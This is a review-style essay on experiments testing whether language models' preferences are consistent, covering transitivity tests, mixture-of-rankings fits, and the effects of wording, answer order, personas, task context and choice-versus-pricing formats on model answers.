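A cycle like this can arise even if every single answer comes from a perfectly orderly ranking. The explanation comes from the theory of voting, where the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time:

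- A ≻ B ≻ C
- B ≻ C ≻ A
- C ≻ A ≻ B

If a model answers each run using one of three equally likely rankings (A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B), then over many runs it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each about two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, even though none of the rankings contains one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models work somewhat like this. Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text that models learn from, and many different people then judged the models' answers in training. The researchers call the result a "parliament of thoughts". To look for the separate rankings, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

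P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ) ]

Each component k has its own score θᵢₖ for every item, and the model uses that component with probability πₖ. αₖ is the probability that the model picks at random. Chawla and colleagues included it because models sometimes declined to judge a hard dilemma and said they were picking at random.

They allowed up to five components and summarised their weights πₖ as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two components with equal weights count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4 because the smaller component contributes less.

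| Respondent | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
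| Human voters | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The counts follow no obvious pattern. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking of whom to sacrifice and about three rankings of jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B is the other way round. The 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B is close to the maximum of five that the fit allowed, so it more likely reflects that limit than five value systems. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered the true components well when there were three or fewer and less well when there were five. Four of the 29 fits, including OLMo's on jokes, failed the researchers' checks that the fitting procedure had settled.

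The human figure comes from the pooled votes of many people. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, to sparing doctors and executives. These differences are probably disagreements between voters. A rerun model should be compared with one person who is asked again, and the pooled votes don't show how often that person would change their mind.

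It is also unclear whether a model keeps to one ranking throughout a run, because each run contained a single comparison and the fit uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. DeepSeek-R1 14B may draw one of five equally likely rankings at the start of each run, in which case two runs would share a ranking one time in five. But the data fit equally well if it draws a new ranking for every question within a run. Testing this would require asking for several comparisons in the same run and checking whether the answers belong to the same ranking.

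### Predicting pairs the fit had not seen

A mixture with five sets of scores can fit more data than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence that the mixture is better. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups. They hid all the answers for each group in turn, fitted both models to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. The mixture predicted as well as or better than the single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

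On jokes and city populations, the gains were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the answers being close to a single ranking, but they found more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four of the seven on city populations. The additional components in those tasks seem to have added little that carried over to new pairs.

The test shows that some of the variation is structured, because patterns in pure noise would not help to predict unseen pairs. It doesn't establish that the structure consists of separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look the same. For instance, a model that happened to attend to age in one run might value the child more and the old woman less in that run, without having a separate ranking for such occasions. They also had no independent evidence for the components, and suggest looking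 for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

### Mixtures on questions of fact

Several components need not mean several sets of values, because models can also have several when comparing city populations. Four of the seven models had more than two components on that task. In two smaller components of DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together have 41% of the weight, Denver ranks third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York. In the largest component, it ranks 41st. Denver is actually the 19th-largest city in the country.

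Differences in values can't explain ranking Denver as the third-largest city. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern "structured confusion" because the errors concentrate on particular cities. Strong violations occurred in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. An appendix lists the overall rate for this model as 42%, with no explanation for the difference. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

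A plausible cause is that DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons before it answers, recalls different figures for Denver in different runs. Denver could then move up and down while the model's ranking of the other cities stayed much the same. The same thing could happen on the Moral Machine if a model were unsure how to think about executives, for example. So we can't tell from the fitted components whether a model has several moral outlooks or one outlook and a few items it is unsure about.

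### Uneven noise can break the strong condition

The test that Chawla and colleagues use assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. They treat their result as evidence against any single ranking with noise, including the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues. But that model gives each outcome its own variance, which is enough to break the strong condition.

Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. B and C each have a variance of 0.5, but the model is very unsure about A, which has a variance of 8.5. The Thurstonian formula gives these rates:

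- A beats B: Φ(1/√9) ≈ 63%
- B beats C: Φ(1/√1) ≈ 84%
- A beats C: Φ(2/√9) ≈ 75%

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, so its rate here is nine points too low. Yet the model has only one ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C, with a lot of uncertainty about A. Denver may be an example of this, although its scores form separate clusters that a single bell curve would describe poorly.

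But different variances can't produce a majority cycle, because the option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time. A Thurstonian model therefore always meets the weak condition. It also obeys moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates. In the example, A beats C 75% of the time, and the smaller of the other rates is 63%. A clear violation of either condition would count against the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues in a way that a violation of the strong condition doesn't.

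Several fits also suggest that mixtures are not the main cause of the strong violations. On half-lives, the fit for OLMo 3 7B had one component and a median excess shortfall of 0.077, while the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B had four components and an excess of only 0.021. On the Moral Machine, the fit for Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, but the excess was 0.033.

The letters used to label the options may explain part of this. In the published procedure, the software picked two random letters for each pair and kept them for every rerun of that pair. A model biased towards some letters would then tend to pick the same option on every rerun, for a reason unrelated to the items. This could break the strong condition even with the wording and order held fixed. An appendix mentions a check for label effects but reports results only for wording and order. Random letters couldn't explain the better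 predictions on hidden pairs, though, because the letters on one pair carry no information about another.

### How common are majority cycles?

Chawla and colleagues illustrate a majority cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, but don't report how often such cycles occurred. In their appendix, they say they will give an excess rate for violations of the weak condition, but the table lists only the strong shortfall and a measure based on the Bradley–Terry formula. Other experiments give some idea of how often cycles occur.

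Jee and Shaw found majority cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of film triples, depending on the model. Coin tosses would give 25%. Answers simulated from each model's own Bradley–Terry scores gave 16.1% to 19.9%, so the real choices were more consistent than those scores predict. This is partly because the models ran at temperature 0, where they don't pick each option at random with a fixed probability. Most pairs also had very few answers, so some of the cycles may come from close pairs where the majority favored the less preferred film by chance.

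In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) avoided that problem by reading the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from 20 open-weight models. They used gambles designed to provoke cycles in people's choices. In one set, the gambles run in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. The same person may notice the difference in odds between the first and last gambles and take the smaller prize, which completes a cycle.

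The models produced 330 cycles in 6,000 triples, or 5.5%. One model had none, while Qwen 3 30B had at least 54 in 300. About two-thirds of the cycles ran in the direction this rule predicts. A model can produce cycles like these on every run, without noise or a mixture of rankings, by comparing different pairs on different features.

Showing the models their earlier choices made them less consistent. When Song and colleagues put the ten most recent choices in the prompt, the average number of gamble sets without a majority cycle fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and it fell in all 12 models tested. Many of these models were small or old, such as Llama 2 7B. Models also failed to repeat their choice when the same pair came back in reverse order, even if it was the next question. This is surprising, given the concern that models keep later answers in line with earlier ones.

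These rates are all well above the less than 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the largest models, but two films or two similar gambles are much harder to rank than an asteroid and a kayak. A cycle also counts the same whether the majorities in it are 51% or 95%, and cycles made of near-ties are very weak evidence against a single ranking.

### Can a mixture explain the choices?

A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle, as in the voting paradox, but there is a limit to how strong the cycle can be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any mixture, the rates at which the model makes these three choices therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two-thirds. If a model made each choice 90% of the time, the rates would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could account for them.

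Replacing the rate for "C over A" with 1 − p_AC gives the triangle inequality:

p_AB + p_BC − p_AC ≤ 1

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same inequality to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, whose preferences could shift from moment to moment and still be orderly at each moment.

The inequality also applies to noisy single rankings. Each draw of noise in a Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry model puts the options in some order, so these models are also mixtures of orderings. Choices that violate the inequality therefore can't exactly fit either the mixture of Chawla and colleagues or the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues.

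Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They showed each model two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Every set contained seven descriptions, each of a violation of a different moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders made 12 sets per model and 60 in all. As in the gambling experiment, the researchers read the probabilities of the models' answers directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

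In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices contained no majority cycle. If the choices were made by coin toss, this would happen in about one set in 400. But only 13 sets (22%) fitted any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven items.

A model can have a clear ranking and still fail the mixture test, so the low figure for mixtures is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it seems. Suppose a model picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95%, and A over C 85%. It clearly ranks A first and C last, but it fails the test because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.85 is 1.05, which is above the limit of 1. A model that chose at random every time would pass. This probably explains why more choice sets passed in the gambling experiment as the temperature rose. The result of Wasson and colleagues is therefore compatible with models having a definite ranking but being oddly uncertain about particular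 pairs. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, at least in models that answer without reasoning first.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed the mixture test on every individual set. The pooled rankings were nearly the same across these four models but matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Averaging can produce choices that fit a mixture even when the choices on individual sets don't, but it can't do the reverse, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture.

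Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. They repeated the test for strong violations within each wording and order, but didn't recount the components for each one. Some of the rankings they found may therefore be specific to a particular wording or order, and a model given the same prompt again might not switch between them.

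## Do the choices survive a change of wording, order or answer options?

A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt might still answer a different version of it differently. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after changing details that shouldn't matter. They translated the English questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They also replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with phrasings such as "Which of these choices would you select?", and swapped the labels A and B for Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes.

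They also put a long, unrelated task before the questions. For example, before asking about saving a child from a terminal illness, they included a bug report about a plotting library, some of its code and a request for a fix. The utilities still correlated strongly with those from the questions alone. When the researchers followed seven outcomes through ten stages of such a task, the fitted means hardly drifted.

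So these two models' rankings don't depend on the letter "A", on English or on an otherwise empty prompt. But both models come from one developer, and none of the changes gave a reason to choose differently. The method can also miss small changes in preference, because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them.

### What a high correlation can hide

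Suppose the utilities follow a bell curve, and those fitted under two wordings have a correlation of r. The share of pairs that the two wordings put in opposite orders is then

arccos(r) / π

with the angle in radians. For a list of 500 outcomes, this gives:

| Correlation between wordings | Pairs in opposite order | Number of pairs, out of 124,750 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.4% | about 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | about 5,600 |
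| 0.96 | 9.0% | about 11,300 |
| 0.90 | 14.4% | about 17,900 |

Nearly all the reversals are between outcomes of similar value. At a correlation of 0.99, two outcomes whose underlying utilities differ by a tenth of a standard deviation would swap places about 37% of the time, while outcomes a full standard deviation apart would almost never swap.

Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations with those for randomly generated utilities, which should be close to zero. Higher correlations rule out an arbitrary ranking, but they don't show whether a model chooses consistently between options with similar utilities, and the paper's exchange rates depend on those choices.

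### Survey formats and cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in format had much larger effects. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0, using 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in your life. The models answered on a four-point scale. The researchers changed only whether the list started with "Very important" or "Not at all important", and whether the model replied with a number or the option's words.

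Changes of format often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers. That standard deviation was 0.114 across 15 countries, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model would shift by 0.114 if it moved only about a third of its answers one step in the same direction. The countries are close together partly because each national figure averages over many people who disagree. Shifts of this size undermine a claim that a model has, say, French rather than Nigerian values, but they don't mean that its answers are random.

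Khan and colleagues also tested a hiring decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects, of at most 0.088. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant had effects of up to 0.367. The largest effect, 0.770, came from requiring the model to give reasons when the letters contrasted long-term with short-term thinking, but the same requirement had almost no effect (0.015) when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

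Some of these changes alter more than the wording, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things in a letter. The request for reasons told the model to explain itself before giving a rating, but the reply template put the rating first, so it is unclear whether the models thought before choosing or justified a rating they had already given. Either way, the request changed which letters the models favoured, even though it added no information about the candidates.

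### GPT-4o with a neutral option

Khan and colleagues then tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They used the same 11 countries and kept most of the wording, but asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, instead of requiring it to answer "A" or "B". One version had a five-point scale, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. The other had a four-point scale without the middle option.

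They asked about every pair of the 11 countries three times in each order, at temperature 1, which gave 330 answers on each scale. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all the countries had the same score. On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others.

Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely constructed in response to the format. The format determines whether GPT-4o expresses a preference, but it doesn't explain which country GPT-4o prefers. If GPT-4o had no lean towards any country, its forced answers should favour each about equally when averaged over both orders. Similarly, someone who says they would be happy with either of two restaurants, but picks the Italian one nine times out of ten when pressed, has some inclination towards it.

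GPT-4o may have a preference that is too weak to state when it can answer "No preference", but strong enough to produce a lopsided exchange rate when it can't. Or it may have learned the rule that one should value lives equally, and apply it whenever one of the answers expresses it.

The unanimous neutral answers suggest a rule of staying neutral. If there were only a weak lean, we might expect an occasional "Somewhat prefer" for the countries furthest apart, but there were none in 330 answers, so the rate is probably below 1%. Such a rule would itself be a consistent preference, and a desirable one, but it would offer less protection in a task with no neutral answer, such as deciding which of two patients to list first.

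A better test would compare unequal numbers of lives. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, while the exchange rates came from outcomes in which the numbers varied. On the five-point scale, a model that values lives equally should strongly prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese person. If GPT-4o answered "No preference" to that question too, that would support the exchange rate.

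### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes picked "A" whichever option came first. Offered a car or $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the amount to $10,000, the model took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, the model took the car. They concluded that the model had learned to express indifference by always picking "A" when it had to choose. On other close pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B".

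Their wider evidence is that, across many models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted choices on held-out pairs much better than utilities fitted without the averaging.

This is a good defence against the claim that order effects make the whole ranking meaningless, but it doesn't explain the neutral-option result. If GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities and expressed this by always picking "A", its choices in the two orders would cancel out and every country would come out equal. The countries came out unequal in the original experiment and on the four-point scale, each of which covered both orders. So indifference can't explain why GPT-4o ranks the countries when forced to choose but reports no preference when offered a neutral option.

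The car example also has a simpler explanation, in which the first option gets a small bonus b. The model then picks A whenever

U(A) + b > U(B)

The model picks "A" in both orders if the two utilities differ by less than b, and the better option in both if they differ by more. This produces the same answers about the car, and averaging the two orders would improve the fit just as much. The better fit therefore shows that position matters mainly in close calls, but not that the model is expressing anything by picking "A".

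Even if picking "A" in both orders means that the model has no preference, it may not rank the two options at all, rather than rank them equally. Slightly improving one option can separate these cases. If GPT-4o values the car and $3,000 equally, and prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,500 over the car. If it still picks "A" in both orders, it didn't value the car and $3,000 equally. The three prices in the example are too far apart for this test.

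### Thirty models and two payments

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) come close to that test with a larger experiment in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. They varied the order of the options and their labels (a and b, or x and y), and framed the scenario in eight ways, such as a personal choice or a committee's decision. Some prompts also gave a date by which the outcome mattered. Each model answered 960 prompts.

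With no date given, order made a large difference to some models and very little to others:

| Model | Chose the later payment when it came second | Chose the later payment when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 preferred the later payment whichever option came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked the second option. Pooling the two orders gives it a 62% preference for the later payment, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute to the position of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting.

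Haiku's answers don't look like indifference either. It picked the second option in both orders in 77% of the matched pairs of prompts. Every combination of framing and labels appeared with all three sums, so the rate couldn't have exceeded 33% if Haiku had done this at only one sum in each combination. In most combinations, it must have done so at two or three sums. But someone who prefers more money to less can't find $20,000 soon exactly as good as both $100,000 and $300,000 in ten years. Haiku seems to have had no settled view across a wide range of sums, and to have chosen by position instead.

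The prompts with dates give even clearer evidence. When the money must arrive within two years, only the six-month payment meets the deadline, so there is a right answer and no reason to be indifferent. Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model, picked whichever payment was listed first in every pair of prompts with a two-year deadline. Making the later payment five times as large hardly changed this. With no deadline, the same model chose the later payment at least 92% of the time in either order. The order affected its choices when the question required reasoning that it failed to do. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the payment that would arrive in time.

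Models show similar habits on exam questions, where indifference isn't the issue. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA 30B chose A on 34.6% of a balanced set of four-option questions and D on only 15.8%. Zheng and colleagues traced most of this bias to the letters rather than the positions. In the payment experiment, however, most models kept their answers when the labels changed from a and b to x and y, except at some of the deadlines that required reasoning. So these habits may differ between models. Many models seem to fall back on a letter or a position when nothing else settles the answer, whether they are indifferent, undecided or confused.

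Averaging the two orders is still the right precaution when measuring preferences. But it can't reveal a preference the model doesn't have, and it doesn't help a user who asks once and sees only one order.

Changing the framing of the scenario had less predictable effects. When no date was given, it shifted some models' preference for the later payment by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. One of the framings emphasised long-term thinking, which is arguably a reason to choose the later payment.

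### The same choice inside a writing task

Mazeika and colleagues found that a software log in the prompt made little difference, but the log was unrelated to the choice that followed. In ordinary use, a model often has to choose as part of a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested the choices five models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models also answered a bare question as a neutral context. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B".

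They used 50 outcomes in six areas, including money, animals and human life, and compared every pair ten times in each order. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. By the formula above, this means two contexts would put roughly 9% of pairs, or about 110 of the 1,225, in opposite orders. Outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places between contexts, and 60.8% of them changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

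Most of the movement was among outcomes close in value. World events moved least, by 1.4 places on average, because they include extremes such as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Animals moved 3.1 places and human lives 2.9. The human-life outcomes include seven that each prevent one death in a different region of the world. These ought to be nearly equal in value, so a small shift can reorder them.

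The broad ordering therefore holds, but the exact ranks change, and some of those changes matter. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did this for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A safety evaluation that used only the bare question would have missed this.

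Ratios between utilities were less stable than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the effect of context, because noise alone would make the five estimates differ. The ratios also aren't the same measure as the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues. But they give good reason to doubt that an exchange rate like ten lives for one would be the same in every context.

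Rankings in the neutral context differed from the others more than those in any other context except the Reddit post. In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. All five models ranked richer countries, those of the Global North, higher than their average across the contexts when given the bare question, and lower than that average in the video script. Most experiments on preferences use a bare question, so their results may not be typical of how the same models choose during a task.

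The researchers say their experiment can't show whether a model's own preferences change with context, because a model writing a Reddit post may instead be predicting what the user wants to post. Context also affected answers to factual questions about democracy and life expectancy, where 31% of the comparisons between contexts differed significantly, compared with 40% for matters of taste. Changing the temperature had a significant effect in 5% of tests, which is what chance alone would produce.

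In both tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Stronger models may adapt more to the task, or their answers may be less noisy, which would make a shift of the same size easier to detect.

### Who tells the story

Moral judgments seem less stable than the broad utility rankings, because many everyday disputes are close calls. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the disputes in various ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

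Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of disputes when asked the same question again. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%. These versions told the story either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In 37.9% of disputes, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

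Changing the narrator shouldn't affect who was at fault, but in a third-person account the user is no longer a party to the dispute, and earlier research found that models tend to side with the user. Changing the point of view also means rewriting the whole text, so some of the difference between 7.5% and 24.3% may come from other changes in wording. As with the utilities, flips were most common in close cases, here the disputes where the model's verdict already varied between reruns, especially those where it had blamed nobody.

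Changing the instructions affected verdicts even more than rewriting the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 disputes, original and rewritten, and changed only how they asked for a verdict. Two formats required the model to choose one of the fixed verdicts, but differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained itself first. Their verdicts matched 67.6% of the time. A third format gave the model the dispute with no instructions, and only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three.

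The 35.7% probably exaggerates the instability. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the free replies into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of replies. Cases where nobody was to blame are also the least stable, and the sample contained as many of them as of any other kind. The 67.6% doesn't depend on sorting free replies, so it is better evidence that the format of a request can change a moral verdict.

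### Answering as someone else

Asking a model to answer as a different person, or persona, is a stronger intervention than changing the context, but some values still hardly change. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two psychological questionnaires about values, using 200 personas with random ages, religions, jobs and countries for each. The rankings of values with and without personas had correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

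This is partly because the scores are averages over 200 random personas, so the effects of opposite personas cancel out. But on questions about harm and fairness, about 90% of individual answers fell on two neighbouring points of the six-point scale, whatever the persona. Answers about tradition varied far more, with average scores ranging from 2.48 for personas with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Lee and colleagues suggest that training fixes the values developers care most about, while the prompt can still change others. They also warn that the models may be reproducing stereotypes about religious people.

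The ranking of five moral values held across hundreds of personas but changed when Lee and colleagues shuffled the questions. In the original order, harm ranked highest, at 0.60 above the average answer. After the shuffle, it fell to 0.14 and purity overtook it. The rankings from the two orders have a correlation of only 0.6, although five values are too few for a precise comparison.

Personas with well-known opinions can change the ranking almost completely. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The stability they found for GPT-4o therefore applies to the character it plays by default, which a prompt can change.

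Didenko and colleagues tested roles that are closer to how people use models. Each of their 224 scenarios offers two defensible actions, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. Depending on the scenario, the model advises a person, acts as their agent, chooses on their behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. Across 20 models, the models chose the more secular or independent action 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging others.

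The models' rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, while some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Language had less effect. When eleven of the models answered the same scenarios in Russian, their scores changed by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some models changed much more between roles than others. On obedience versus independence, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles was 0.07 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.31 for GPT-5. But each role had its own 28 scenarios on this scale, and differences between the scenarios alone could produce a gap of nearly 0.2, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that the role itself mattered.

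The fixed order of the options is a bigger problem. Where the researchers could identify the secular or independent option automatically, it came second 91.5% of the time, and they never swapped the order in the main experiment. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include the number of scenarios or the models tested. A model that tended to pick the second option, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when choosing between payments, would appear to strongly favor independence on this test.

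## Do ratings, choices, prices and free answers show the same preferences?

Most of the experiments so far had a model pick one of two options. A researcher can also ask the model to rate or price each option, or to say in its own words what it would do. If one stable preference produces all these answers, they should broadly agree. Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that the prices people put on options often disagree with their choices.

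### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment with pairs of bets. Each pair had a P-bet, with a high probability of a modest prize, and a $-bet, with a low probability of a large prize. An 80% chance of $350 and a 20% chance of $1,400, each worth $280 on average, would make such a pair. Participants chose between the two bets and separately stated how much money each was worth to them. Many chose the P-bet but put a higher value on the $-bet, while few did the opposite. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to disappear under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it didn't.

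Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe three kinds of explanation for preference reversals. The first is that people's preferences form a cycle, so that for some sum of cash they prefer the $-bet to the cash, the cash to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. The second is that the method of asking influences the answer. Someone naming a price may start from the $1,400 prize and not come down far enough, while someone choosing between the bets may think more about the chance of winning. The third is that people's answers are partly random, in a way that produces more reversals in one direction than the other.

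Loomes and Pogrebna tested these explanations by inferring prices from choices instead of asking for them. In their first experiment, the P-bet was a 70% chance of £15 and the $-bet a 30% chance of £40. The 101 participants chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £12, four times for each sum. If someone always takes the bet over £7 and always takes £8 over the bet, the bet is worth about £7.50 to them. With prices inferred this way, only 10 of the 101 showed a reversal in either direction.

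The classic pattern of reversals returned strongly when people stated their prices directly. So their choices were consistent with each other, and so were their prices, but the prices implied different preferences from the choices. This counts against the idea that cyclic preferences cause most reversals, and suggests that people decide on prices and choices in different ways.

### Four models and 28 pairs of bets

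A preregistered experiment in 2026 repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, some with nearly equal average payoffs and others with one bet modestly better on average. In each call, a model either chose between the two bets in a pair or named a selling price for one of them. The experimenter tried three formats: probabilities as decimals, probabilities as fractions, and bets described as things already owned. Each model ran at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which affect how much it works through a problem before answering. The experiment included eight more pairs as a check and sampled every question ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls.

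No single run included both a choice and a price, so the experimenter calculated how often a choice drawn at random would disagree with prices drawn at random. Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer bet, and q the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet has the higher price, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q

The first term is the classic reversal and the second is its opposite. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. With decimal probabilities, the averages across the four models were:

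| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The last row is the average gap between c and q. This is the least that the choices and prices could disagree, however they were matched up.

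Inconsistency fell in all four models at the highest setting, most for Claude Opus 4.7 and least for GPT-5.5, but stayed substantial. The difference between total and minimum inconsistency, which comes from answers that vary from run to run, shrank from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6. The minimum fell less, from 34.2% to 27.1%. So the higher settings mostly made answers steadier and did less to make choices and prices agree.

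The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight check pairs, where one bet was plainly better than the other, so they could compare bets well enough when there was nothing to trade off. Like people, they contradicted themselves more often when one bet had the better odds and the other the bigger prize. They may have learned this pattern from human writing in general, or from the many published descriptions of this experiment. Testing them on bets that look unlike the textbook examples would help to separate these explanations.

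The measure can count ties as inconsistency. Suppose a model works out that both bets are worth $280 on average, prices both at $280, and always chooses the safer one. This is consistent, because someone who values two bets equally can choose either. But because ties count as half, q is 0.5 and the model's inconsistency rate is 50%, all of it in the classic direction. The experimenter treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, and some pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, so ties could account for part of the total inconsistency.

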